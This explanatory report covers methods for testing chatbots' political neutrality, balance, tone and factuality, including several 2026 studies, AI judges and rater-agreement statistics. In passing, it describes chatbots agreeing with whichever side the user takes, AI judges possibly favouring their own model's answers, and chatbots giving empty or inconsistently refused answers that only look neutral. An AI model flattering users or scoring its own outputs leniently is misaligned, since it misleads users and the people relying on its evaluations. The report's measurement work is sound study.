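The word limit explains a good deal, since an answer with room for only one argument can't be balanced. The other instructions also mattered, perhaps because one of them called the answer an "essay", and essays usually argue for something. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

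The last step removed questions on which fewer than 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The results suggest that 19 of the 30 questions remained. One removed question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans reject this, so a model that also rejects it isn't siding with the left. Dropping such questions is reasonable, but it means the last row reports results on an easier test than the other rows do.

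GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also judged whether the remaining answers showed a preference. Although 81 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained arguments from both sides, 73 per cent favoured the left at least slightly, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were therefore like the reply about the minimum wage, which included both sides but reached a conclusion that favoured one. Counting arguments measures balance only in the sense of whether each side appears at all. The Post's test made GPT-5.5 look more one-sided than it is in ordinary use, but the same count on longer answers would have missed most of its lean.

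### Classifying many pieces of writing

People also ask chatbots to write opinion pieces, social media posts and other texts. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology tested chatbots on such requests before Sweden's 2026 election. Röttger, the critic of questionnaires, was one of them.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tested versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok with 77 writing tasks on each of 107 political issues, from nationalising schools to cutting taxes. This produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, issue and task. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal, then compared the results with the positions of the Swedish parties.

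No model clearly favoured one party, and most were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender. When the researchers explicitly asked for an argument for or against a proposal, the models largely wrote one.

With so many texts, a few odd answers or clumsy prompts can't change the result much. The tasks are also far closer to real use than a quiz. But a model can score in the middle overall without writing any balanced texts. If it always argued for nationalising schools and for tax cuts, its texts would agree with the left on one issue and the right on the other. A reader who asked only about schools would get one side every time. Testers should therefore publish the share of neutral texts and the results for each issue, as well as the overall position.

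The political center also differs between Sweden and the United States. Government-funded health care is uncontroversial among conservatives in many countries, while the Post counted support for a single-payer system as left-leaning. A company that sells the same chatbot everywhere therefore can't make it centrist in every country.

The Swedish texts also came from isolated requests. The researchers plan to study what happens when a chatbot can draw on a user's earlier messages, which may matter a lot for opinion pieces.

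### Paired prompts and the companies' own tests

A single answer can look fair until someone compares it with the answer to a parallel request. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for strong criticism of Christianity and of Islam. For Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms, including abuse, colonialism and sexual shame. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack", offered criticism of specific laws and movements, and stressed that Muslims are diverse. Each answer is defensible alone, but the two hold the religions to different standards.

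Anthropic's even-handedness test uses pairs of requests from opposing sides of a political dispute. A model does well if it helps both sides to a similar extent when the requests are acceptable, or declines both when they aren't. Anthropic published the prompts, so others can run the test on newer models. When Phan and colleagues did so in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82 and Grok 4.3 scored 53.

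OpenAI's published test scores each answer separately for five forms of bias and does not compare the helpfulness of paired answers. It might show that an answer on Christianity is harsh, but not that the one on Islam is milder. Stray and colleagues criticise the tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for opaque methods, loosely defined terms and a lack of human raters. They also object that the tests cover only the American divide between left and right. The complaint about opacity is less fair to Anthropic, which has made its prompts public so that competitors' results can be compared on the same test.

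A chatbot can give similar amounts of help on two topics and still treat them differently. For their own benchmark, Phan and colleagues built 50 pairs of American or Western political topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked for both praise and criticism of each topic. One AI judge compared the rhetoric of the two answers in a pair, looking for 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. Another judged how helpful each answer was.

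GPT-5.5 scored 76 per cent for helpfulness but only 38 per cent for consistent rhetoric. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the leading companies' models on both, with 88 and 47 per cent. The later Grok 4.3 scored 72 and 25 per cent, so a newer version isn't always more consistent. An older open model that the researchers had trained for consistency beat them all, with 95 and 61.5 per cent. As expected, the training worked on what it targeted.

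The weakness of this method is that no two topics are equivalent. Obama and Reagan had different policies and scandals, so accurate criticism of them should differ. The judge has to decide which differences the facts justify, and the judge was GPT-5.5, one of the models being tested. The ranking stayed the same when other leading models were the judges, which makes it less likely that the ranking came from GPT-5.5 favouring its own answers, though all the judges could still share a blind spot.

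### Different rules for different questions

Forum AI's NewsBench, with its separate neutrality rules for each type of prompt, comes closest to the approach that Fisher recommends, and she is one of its authors. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe several of these rules. Applied to voter ID laws, they would work roughly like this:

- "Write a speech in favour of voter ID laws." A one-sided speech passes, because the user asked for one. A refusal fails.
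- "Why do racists want voter ID laws?" The answer should correct the premise, but it fails if it overcorrects and argues for the laws.
- "Should states require voter ID?" The answer should present both sides without steering the user towards one.
- "Is the debate about voter ID more complicated than people think?" The answer can discuss complications only if they are real. It fails if it uses "nuance" as cover for a one-sided case.

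The same paragraph in favour of voter ID laws could therefore pass as an answer to the first prompt but fail as an answer to the third. In the Post's count, it would be right-leaning both times.

In Forum AI's pair of voter ID prompts, GPT-5.5 agreed with both opposing claims and Grok 4.3 took the right-wing position twice. Averaging the lean of GPT-5.5's two answers would have made it look perfectly neutral, although each answer only supported the user's own opinion. Testers need paired prompts and a separate verdict on each answer to distinguish this agreement with users from Grok's consistent lean.

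Other failures were less predictable. Asked about political corruption, GPT-5.5 first declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case". Asked about wealth and fairness, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that wealth is associated with less empathy, while Grok dismissed the premise of a similar question as "mostly a stereotype driven by envy". On election prompts, all of Claude Opus 4.7's failures with a clear direction leaned left, as did 92 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 90 per cent of Gemini's, while 76 per cent of Grok's leaned right. Forum AI's launch post doesn't give the number of failures used to calculate these percentages, so Claude's 100 per cent could be based on a few dozen answers or several hundred.

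The method depends on classifying the prompt correctly. "Voter ID laws protect democracy" could be a loaded claim, a request for comment or the start of a request for supporting arguments, and each needs a different answer. Outsiders can't check how the judge handles such cases, because Forum AI keeps its full flowcharts secret. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. The neutrality judge ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of one of the models it scored, though Gemini still scored slightly higher than Claude.

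### What readers perceive

Testers can ask the public to judge answers instead of relying on experts or AI judges. In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and two colleagues at Stanford showed 10,000 Americans how 24 models answered the questions that the Post later used. Participants said whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans.

According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw a left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models that was the strongest of any company's and about four times as strong as Google's. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, although Musk had promised an unbiased chatbot. Since both groups saw this slant, partisan suspicion alone can't easily explain it. Companies have since replaced all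 these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

Stanford's Andrew Hall told the Post that people also preferred neutral answers to answers that favoured their own party. This suggests that companies can build neutral chatbots without losing customers.

However, readers can only notice problems they know enough to recognize. The voter ID reply might seem fair to someone who has never heard the critics' objections. Stray and colleagues also point out that a refusal would score perfectly on this measure.

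### Approval from both sides

To avoid that problem, Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one whose approval among people on each side of an issue is as high and as equal as possible. They tested this definition in 2026 with 7,434 Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

The study covered 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, the researchers chose a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and divided people into sides by their answers rather than their party. This turned out to be sensible, because opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were liberal or conservative overall.

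For each issue, the researchers took ten Reddit posts, two from each of five groups ranging from "strongly for" to "strongly against", and lightly edited them to use as prompts. Five models, given minimal instructions, answered every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt: one for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. That made eight answers to each of 200 prompts, or 1,600 in all.

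Each participant gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". This produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the approval statement, though ratings on the statements were closely correlated. "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1.

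**The formula.** Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the average approval of an answer *y* on the two sides of an issue. First, remove every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The answer with maximum equal approval, *m*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

*m* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*

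Suppose a refusal scores 0.40 with both sides, a balanced answer scores 0.70 and 0.66, and a one-sided answer scores 0.78 and 0.45. The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The one-sided answer is on the frontier because no other answer scores as high with the first side. The balanced answer still wins because its gap is only 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the one-sided answer.

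In theory the formula applies to every possible answer to a prompt, but the researchers could compare only the eight they had. About 19 people rated each answer, too few to judge a single answer reliably, so the researchers averaged the ratings over the ten prompts on each issue.

The first two columns of figures give average approval on the more conservative and more liberal sides of the 20 issues. The last two give the share of issues on which the answers were on the frontier and the share on which they had maximum equal approval.

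| Answers | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, instructed to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

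Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives with their ordinary answers, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. Grok was almost perfectly even and would have tied for first in a ranking by gap size alone, but it was even mostly because neither side liked its answers much. On 19 of the 20 issues, another set of answers did at least as well as Grok's with both sides and better with one.

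Grok's average also hides large differences between issues. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. On school vouchers and the protection of hate speech, most of the models' ordinary answers pleased conservatives more than liberals.

One instruction removed most of GPT-5.4's lean. The balanced answers gained 0.08 in approval among conservatives and lost 0.03 among liberals. People gave about 0.75 to answers written for their own side and less than 0.5 to those written for the other. Balanced answers scored on average less than 10 per cent below answers written for the rater's own side, but the gap was much larger on a few issues, such as abortion among conservatives (26 per cent) and cutting police funding among liberals (14 per cent). When people rated fairness instead of approval, they gave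 balanced answers nearly the same scores as answers that took their own side.

Every issue had at least one type of answer with approval above 0.60 from both sides. This is a modest success, because a score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", and average approval on either side rarely went above 0.70.

Approval was significantly lower when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged, especially for the models' ordinary answers. This is probably because an answer to an angry question has to accept the anger or push back against it, and either can annoy someone. Tests that use only neutral questions, as the MJRC's did, may therefore make chatbots look better than they would in heated conversations. However, the PARETO participants hadn't written the prompts, so the result doesn't show how the people who asked would have reacted.

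Both sides might approve of an answer that repeats a popular myth or leaves out something that embarrasses them both, so approval doesn't show that an answer is true or complete. Stray and colleagues suggest that each side's scrutiny will encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this. All the participants were Americans from one recruitment website. A tester in India could reuse the formula but would need new issues, sides and raters.

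### False balance

Requiring an answer to present both sides works badly when the evidence strongly favours one. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that gives equal space to "yes" and "no" is misleading, however polite it is. A rater who checks only whether both sides appear would give this false balance full marks.

The risk of false balance is greatest on health, where the chatbots in BMJ Future Health's report gave many highly problematic answers. A patient who reads that some people favour chemotherapy and others favour herbal remedies might put off effective treatment. An answer to a question like this should score well for balance only if it makes clear which treatment works.

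Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than whether the climate is changing. NewsBench has a rule against treating strong and weak evidence as equivalent, but the Post's count does not. Gemini was the only model to give arguments on both sides of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and that answer counted towards Gemini's reputation for balance.

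Many questions mix evidence and values. A question about tariffs may involve both whether they raise prices, which is mostly a matter of evidence, and whether cheaper goods are worth the loss of factory jobs, which depends mostly on values. As the LessWrong essay argues, reporting the economic evidence against tariffs doesn't make an answer left-leaning, and most Republicans cited the same evidence before Trump. But the answer would be one-sided if it left out why some people want tariffs anyway, for instance to protect an industry that matters in wartime. A tester can ask an expert to separate the factual part of each question from the rest before anyone sees the answers. Raters would then check the factual part against the evidence and look for competing views only in the rest.

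Readers' complaints are an unreliable guide to false balance. PARETO's participants rarely disliked the balanced answers, but those who did complained of false "both-sides-ism" more often than those who disliked the models' ordinary answers. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Serious people are on both sides of the political dispute over vouchers, so that complaint mostly reflects the participant's own view.

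### Empty answers that look neutral

A chatbot can also avoid favouring a side by saying almost nothing:

> The minimum wage is a complex issue on which people hold many different views. It is important to consider all perspectives and consult a range of reliable sources.

A nonpartisan answer about raising the minimum wage can still fail to tell the user any arguments for or against it. Raters who score only neutrality and tone would probably give such an answer a 5 for both.

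Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes. The models' rhetoric became more consistent, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount, so the average of the two scores hardly changed. A company that reported only the consistency score could have announced a clear improvement.

The best way to avoid rewarding empty answers is to use a measure on which they can't score well. PARETO compares an answer's approval with that of other answers, and NewsBench fails a model that refuses a legitimate request to argue one side. Convovo's percentages leave out refusals, so a model that refused 1,400 times and split its other 37 choices almost evenly between the parties would look neutral. As with factuality scores, these percentages should be reported with the number of refusals.

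A short check is enough when experts or journalists do the rating. After reading the answer, the rater writes down the best argument it gives for each relevant side. The answer loses marks for balance if it gives no argument for one side, and gets the lowest mark if it gives none for any side. This takes a minute or two per answer and would have caught both the empty reply and the voter ID reply that left out the critics.

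## Scoring tone, and telling the four qualities apart

A tone score depends on who the answer is for. The restrained, analytic prose that Dragomir and colleagues wanted suits the MJRC's professional readers, but a worried patient or a 15-year-old doing homework may find it cold or hard to follow. Testers should state which readers they have in mind.

The broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes two faults of tone, with examples from the EBU's test of May and June 2025. One is a tone that doesn't suit the question, such as implying that the user is confused. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. Two astronauts had spent over nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini's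 answer was factually wrong, but the remark about films would have been patronising even if the answer had been right.

The toolkit also lists over-confidence, a tone of authority that misleads the user about how certain the facts are. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT stated in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", and when Perplexity, asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, replied that he had "already escalated it".

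### Over-confidence and smooth writing

The MJRC's definition of tone doesn't mention confidence, and a calm sentence can still be far too certain. The invented reply about a voter ID law gives the wrong year as calmly as everything else, and would probably get a 5 for tone. Raters can recognise a rant on any subject, but they need to know the evidence to recognise over-confidence. If tone is to include confidence, the raters have to be experts or have time to check the evidence. They should also mark down needless doubt, such as "some sources suggest that the law may have passed in 2023".

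AI judges often miss over-confidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small edits to sentences changed seven AI judges' verdicts on whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Three people had checked what each edit did to the claim. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed only 21 per cent of verdicts, and adding an intensifier such as "substantially" changed about 24 per cent. The judges detected broader claims more often, changing 45 per cent of verdicts when an edit extended the claim to a new domain. A change of register, which should have made no difference, changed 5 per cent.

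Some AI judges may even prefer confident answers. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a test of AI judges on investment decisions, cites earlier research in which such judges rewarded confident phrasing whether or not the judgement behind it was sound.

Ordinary readers also notice style more readily than errors. In the PARETO study, Stray and colleagues used a small AI model to sort participants' written comments. Among people who liked a model's ordinary answer, 82 per cent mentioned its clarity, 75 per cent its respectful, neutral tone, and 24 per cent its accuracy. For the balanced answers, 88 per cent mentioned tone and 13 per cent accuracy. The participants may have cared about accuracy but been unable to judge it, since they read the answers in a short survey and nobody asked them to look anything up. Chatbot users are usually in the same position, so they will often miss a wrong date in a well-written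 answer.

### Where tone and neutrality overlap

The MJRC's rubric rewards "descriptive, analytical phrasing" under neutrality and "restrained and analytic" style under tone. A polemical answer therefore loses marks twice, which affects any average of the four scores. The country averages for neutrality and tone were also close, and identical in Spain (4.38) and Japan (4.12). Spain's average for balance was lower, at 3.94.

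Neutrality and tone can still come apart, as two invented sentences show:

- "Congress should raise the minimum wage, because the gains for low-paid workers probably outweigh the loss of some jobs."
- "Politicians have been squabbling about the minimum wage for decades, bless them."

The sentence about Congress takes a side in restrained language, while the one about squabbling politicians is impartial but would look odd in a professional report. A rater following the MJRC's rubric might mark the second sentence down for neutrality as well as tone, because it isn't descriptive or analytical. Testers can avoid this by scoring neutrality only on whether the answer favours a side, and scoring flippant, patronising or emotional wording under tone.

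### One impression, several scores

Clearer definitions won't help if raters form a single impression of an answer and let it affect every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for this effect in human ratings back to work by Thorndike in 1920. An expert who enjoys a well-organised answer may give it a 5 for factuality without checking the figures. An expert annoyed that an answer omits one scandal can lower all four scores.

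The MJRC's design made a halo effect possible, because the same expert scored all four qualities of an answer. Any such effect can't have been complete, however, because the raters gave the answers about France high marks for neutrality and tone but an average of only 3.50 for balance.

PARETO's participants separated the qualities much less. Their ratings of approval, fairness, bias and whether an answer included their view were all moderately to strongly correlated, after Stray and colleagues reversed the bias scores. The researchers had expected this from studies of news credibility by Meyer in 1988 and Yale and colleagues in 2015. In those studies, readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness, completeness and similar qualities formed a single factor, meaning one underlying opinion could explain most of the pattern.

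Some of the correlation in PARETO may have little to do with the answers. A participant who distrusts AI will give low ratings throughout, and one who is in a hurry may tick "agree" for every statement. The statement about bias, the only one for which agreement was a criticism, had the weakest correlations. Strong correlations also don't make the ratings interchangeable. People agreed more readily that an answer was fair than that they approved of it, and they were less willing to say they trusted the AI. Stray and colleagues wanted to measure approval, so a single underlying opinion suited their purpose, but it would be a serious problem for a tester who wanted to publish separate rankings for factuality and balance.

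In NewsBench, by contrast, the rankings differed between qualities. GPT-5.5, for example, came first for factuality but third for neutrality. Wilde and colleagues used a separate AI judge for each quality, so one judge's impression of an answer could not affect all its scores.

This is good evidence that factuality can be scored separately. The evidence is weaker for the other qualities, because the models ranked almost the same on neutrality as on sources, and NewsBench doesn't score tone. The judges also have different biases, such as GPT-5.5's possible leniency towards its own claims, so some of the difference between the rankings may come from the judges rather than the answers.

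### Halo effects in AI judges

Many testers ask an AI judge for all the scores in one reply because it is cheaper. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined how this affects the scores of 12 language models that marked student essays. Good writers tend to do well on several criteria, so a correlation between marks doesn't prove a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one criterion influences its marks on others. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had allowed for the quality of the essays. For six of the cheaper models, the median remaining correlation was 0.31 when they marked five criteria in one reply and 0.16 when they marked each criterion in a separate request.

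People may be no better than AI judges at avoiding halo. On two sets of English essays, none of the AI judges showed more halo than the worse of the two trained human raters. However, the figures varied so much with how halo was calculated that Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

Scoring each quality in a separate request reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used summaries, stories and conversations that people had scored on several qualities. Some texts were about equally good on every quality, while others were uneven, such as a fluent summary full of errors. If fluency influences a model's accuracy scores, they will match the human scores less well on the uneven texts. All ten models had this weakness on at least some qualities, even though they scored one quality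 at a time.

Telling the judge to ignore the other qualities didn't reliably help. Li and Chaturvedi had more success when they deleted irrelevant remarks from the judge's written reasoning and asked it to score again, but the improvement was modest.

Checking claims one by one worked much better for accuracy. When Llama 3.3 70B judged the accuracy of whole summaries, its correlation with the human scores was about 0.2 lower for uneven texts. With FActScore, which checks each claim separately, the gap was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. A judge that receives only the statement "the state passed the law in 2021" can't be influenced by the prose around it. NewsBench's fact-checking judge also receives the full answer, so it may be less protected from that influence.

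### Reading a correlation table

The simplest way to check whether raters are separating the qualities is to calculate the correlation between each pair of scores. A correlation of 1 means one score rises in exact step with the other, and 0 means there is no such relationship. This invented table shows one rater's scores for 200 answers.

| | Neutrality | Factuality | Balance | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
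| Neutrality | 1.00 | | | |
| Factuality | 0.25 | 1.00 | | |
| Balance | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.00 | |
| Tone | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The correlation of 0.85 between neutrality and tone stands out. Its square is 0.72, so the neutrality marks account for about 72 per cent of the variation in the tone marks, and scoring tone separately adds little. Factuality and balance are also related, perhaps because a chatbot that finds poor sources both makes mistakes and misses arguments. Tone and factuality have a correlation of only 0.25, which is reassuring because it suggests that smooth writing did not earn many extra marks for accuracy. If all six correlations had been around 0.85, the four scores would probably have reflected a single overall judgement.

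Low correlations between the scores can mean that raters are telling the four qualities apart, but they also appear when a rater marks carelessly or when nearly every answer gets the same mark for tone.

Factor analysis estimates how few underlying variables could produce the correlations in the table. Here it would probably find two, one for style (neutrality and tone) and one for content (factuality and balance). *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) includes a real table of this kind, based on 210 attempts at consulting tasks by AI agents. Two of its five criteria had a correlation of 0.74, and the researchers concluded that the five were probably measuring two or three things. They did not call any criterion dispensable, because each still added information to the decision on whether to accept the work.

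If the AI judge also gives an overall verdict, testers can check whether that verdict follows from the separate scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, propose measuring how much of the verdict the rubric explains. If the rubric explains very little of it, the judge is relying on something else.

A correlation table can't show why two scores move together. The 0.85 could come from a halo effect, from overlapping definitions, or from chatbots that really are calm whenever they are neutral. A second rater helps to tell these apart. Suppose the two raters' neutrality marks correlate at 0.70. If one rater's neutrality marks correlate at 0.68 with the other's tone marks, neutrality and tone are practically the same thing under this rubric. If they correlate at only 0.40, neutrality and tone are different qualities, and much of the 0.85 came from each rater's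 general impression of the answer.

The MJRC probably has about 240 sets of four marks (eight chatbots on 30 topics), so it could run the first of these checks in minutes. If it published the marks, anyone else could run the check too.

### Planting a single fault

Testers can also write answers with one known fault and see which marks fall. They might start with a corrected version of the voter ID reply, which gives the right year and includes the critics' objections, and make four variants:

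- Change the year of the law to 2021, which should lower only factuality.
- Delete the critics' objections, which should lower only balance.
- Add "The state was right to pass this law", which should lower only neutrality.
- Begin with "You seem to be confused about this", which should lower only tone.

If the patronising opening also lowers the average mark for factuality, the raters are letting tone affect their factuality marks, which is a halo effect. Each rater should see only one variant, mixed in with ordinary answers, because the fault would be obvious in a side-by-side comparison. Since different people then mark each variant, the test needs a fair number of raters, or one strict person could distort the result.

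Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this with AI judges and 18 kinds of fault. For example, they rewrote sentences in a clumsy passive voice, which should lower the mark for fluency but not for factual consistency. Even GPT-4, then one of the best models available, confused the qualities. Models have since improved a lot, but Li and Chaturvedi's results show that the problem persisted in GPT-5.4 mini.

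Planting only one fault is hard. Chen and colleagues wanted to pad sentences with harmless filler, but the AI model that wrote the edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound more certain. In 67 per cent of 46 cases, most annotators judged that the padding changed the strength or scope of the claim. Testers should therefore ask a few people what each variant changes before using it to test others.

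## Who scores, and how agreement is checked

A lawyer who works on elections would probably notice that the invented reply about a voter ID law gives the wrong year and leaves out the critics. A journalist would look up the year, and many ordinary readers would notice nothing wrong. An AI judge with web search would probably catch the wrong year, but it might rate the reply as balanced if its instructions didn't mention omissions. Testers therefore have to choose raters they can afford and then check whether different raters would give similar marks.

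### Experts, journalists, readers and AI judges

Subject experts know the most, but their time is expensive. Forum AI's experts labelled about 2,500 answers, claims and sources for NewsBench. AI judges then marked far more items than experts could have checked at a reasonable price.

Experts on a subject don't necessarily rate answers about it well. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that expert intuition is reliable only when the field has patterns regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Doctors often get such feedback on their diagnoses, but a specialist in Indian politics rarely finds out whether a paragraph about caste was balanced. Forum AI therefore turns its experts' reasoning into explicit rules.

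Those rules still reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them. For *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, the news site Statement asked the rated chatbots to comment on NewsBench. ChatGPT replied that the benchmark measures how closely an answer resembles professional newsroom work, when it should measure how close the answer is to the truth. The objection is fair, even though ChatGPT is one of the products being tested. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus isn't objective truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

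For practical questions, the best expert may be an official. Fortune (2024) reported that election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University in early 2024 to rate five models' answers to questions such as where to find the nearest polling place. A Philadelphia city commissioner who took part was probably better at rating these answers than a professor of politics would have been.

Journalists know less about each subject but are trained to check facts, and broadcasters already employ them. The EBU's 271 journalists marked about 11 answers each. Testers can also give journalists the facts in advance. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists used NewsGuard's fact-check documents to analyse answers to 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian claims. Such documents make marking quicker, but any errors in them carry over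 into the scores.

Ordinary readers are easy to recruit in large numbers, and only they can show how an answer comes across to the public, but they are poor at finding mistakes and omissions. AI judges cost the least and can rate thousands of answers overnight, but they have their own biases.

### Points, passes and grades of severity

Raters agree more easily when each point on the scale has a written description, known as an anchor. The MJRC gave its experts anchors for every score from 1 to 5. For balance, a set of anchors might look like this (these are invented):

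- 5: gives the best argument of every relevant side
- 4: gives reasons for every side, but treats one only briefly
- 3: mentions every side, but gives no reasons for one of them
- 2: leaves out a relevant side
- 1: leaves out a side and presents the other as settled fact

Anyone who knew that voter ID laws have critics would give the reply about them a 2. Without anchors, one rater might give it a 3 because it is well written, and another might give it a 1 because the omission is serious.

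Pass-or-fail scoring gives raters fewer ways to disagree, but it can turn a small difference of opinion into a complete disagreement. Suppose one expert finds an answer slightly one-sided and another finds it just about fair. They might give it a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale, but under NewsBench's pass-or-fail scoring, one would fail it and the other would pass it.

The EBU's severity grades have a similar weak point between "some issues" and "significant issues", because the headline figure counts only the significant ones. To help journalists apply the two grades consistently, the organisers gave them written and video briefings and examples of both. They also let journalists answer "don't know", which is better than forcing a guess. Journalists chose it for accuracy on only 41 of the 2,709 answers.

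A longer scale doesn't help if raters use only a small part of it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story ideas from 1 to 7 on four criteria. On every criterion, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81 per cent of their scores on two neighbouring points.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same mark. It can be misleading when most answers deserve the same mark, because two careless raters who passed nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

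alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how much the raters disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how much they would have disagreed if all their marks had been shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two raters each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They both pass 70 answers, both fail 10 and disagree about the other 20, so *D*ₒ is 0.20. Between them they have given 200 marks, of which 160 are passes (140 from the answers both passed and 20 from the disputed ones) and 40 are fails. If someone draws two of these marks at random, the chance of getting one pass and one fail is

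*D*ₑ = (2 × 160 × 40) / (200 × 199) = 0.32

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.32, or about 0.38. The raters agreed on 80 per cent of the answers, but they would have agreed on 68 per cent if their marks had been shuffled.

The same 80 per cent can produce very different alphas, depending on how common fails are:

| Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.38 |
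| 78 | 2 | 20 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the raters hardly ever agree on which answers are bad, which is what a tester most needs to know.

For scores from 1 to 5, a common version of alpha squares the difference between the two marks, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Forum AI aims for an alpha of at least 0.67, following Krippendorff's guidance for moderate agreement. But a high alpha doesn't mean the raters are right, since two raters with the same blind spot can agree perfectly.

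### Why experts agreed less on truth than on neutrality

Wilde and colleagues measured agreement among NewsBench's experts on items that had not been used to write the rules or adjust the AI judges.

| What the experts judged | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Neutrality of an answer | 0.72 | 0.60–0.83 |
| State control of a source | 0.69 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Lean of a non-neutral answer | 0.65 | 0.51–0.78 |
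| Truth of a claim | 0.39 | 0.26–0.51 |

Experts agreed no more on factuality scores than on political neutrality scores. Their written reasons show that they mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, and less often about the facts themselves. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Many governments have complained about the council, so an expert who reads "most" loosely will accept the claim, but one who wants a count showing more than half will reject it.

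The neutrality rules left raters less room to disagree because each rule came with examples of answers that pass and fail. For factuality, the main instruction was to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and experts can disagree about what is clear.

The low alpha for truth also looks worse than it is, because only about a fifth of the claims in this test were false. If each expert called about a fifth of them false, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on roughly 80 per cent of the claims, as in the worked example, and an alpha of 0.72 would require agreement on about 91 per cent. Still, disagreement on a fifth of nearly 300 claims means about 60 were disputed, as many as were false. A senior expert decided the disputed cases, so the official answers depend heavily on how strict that person was.

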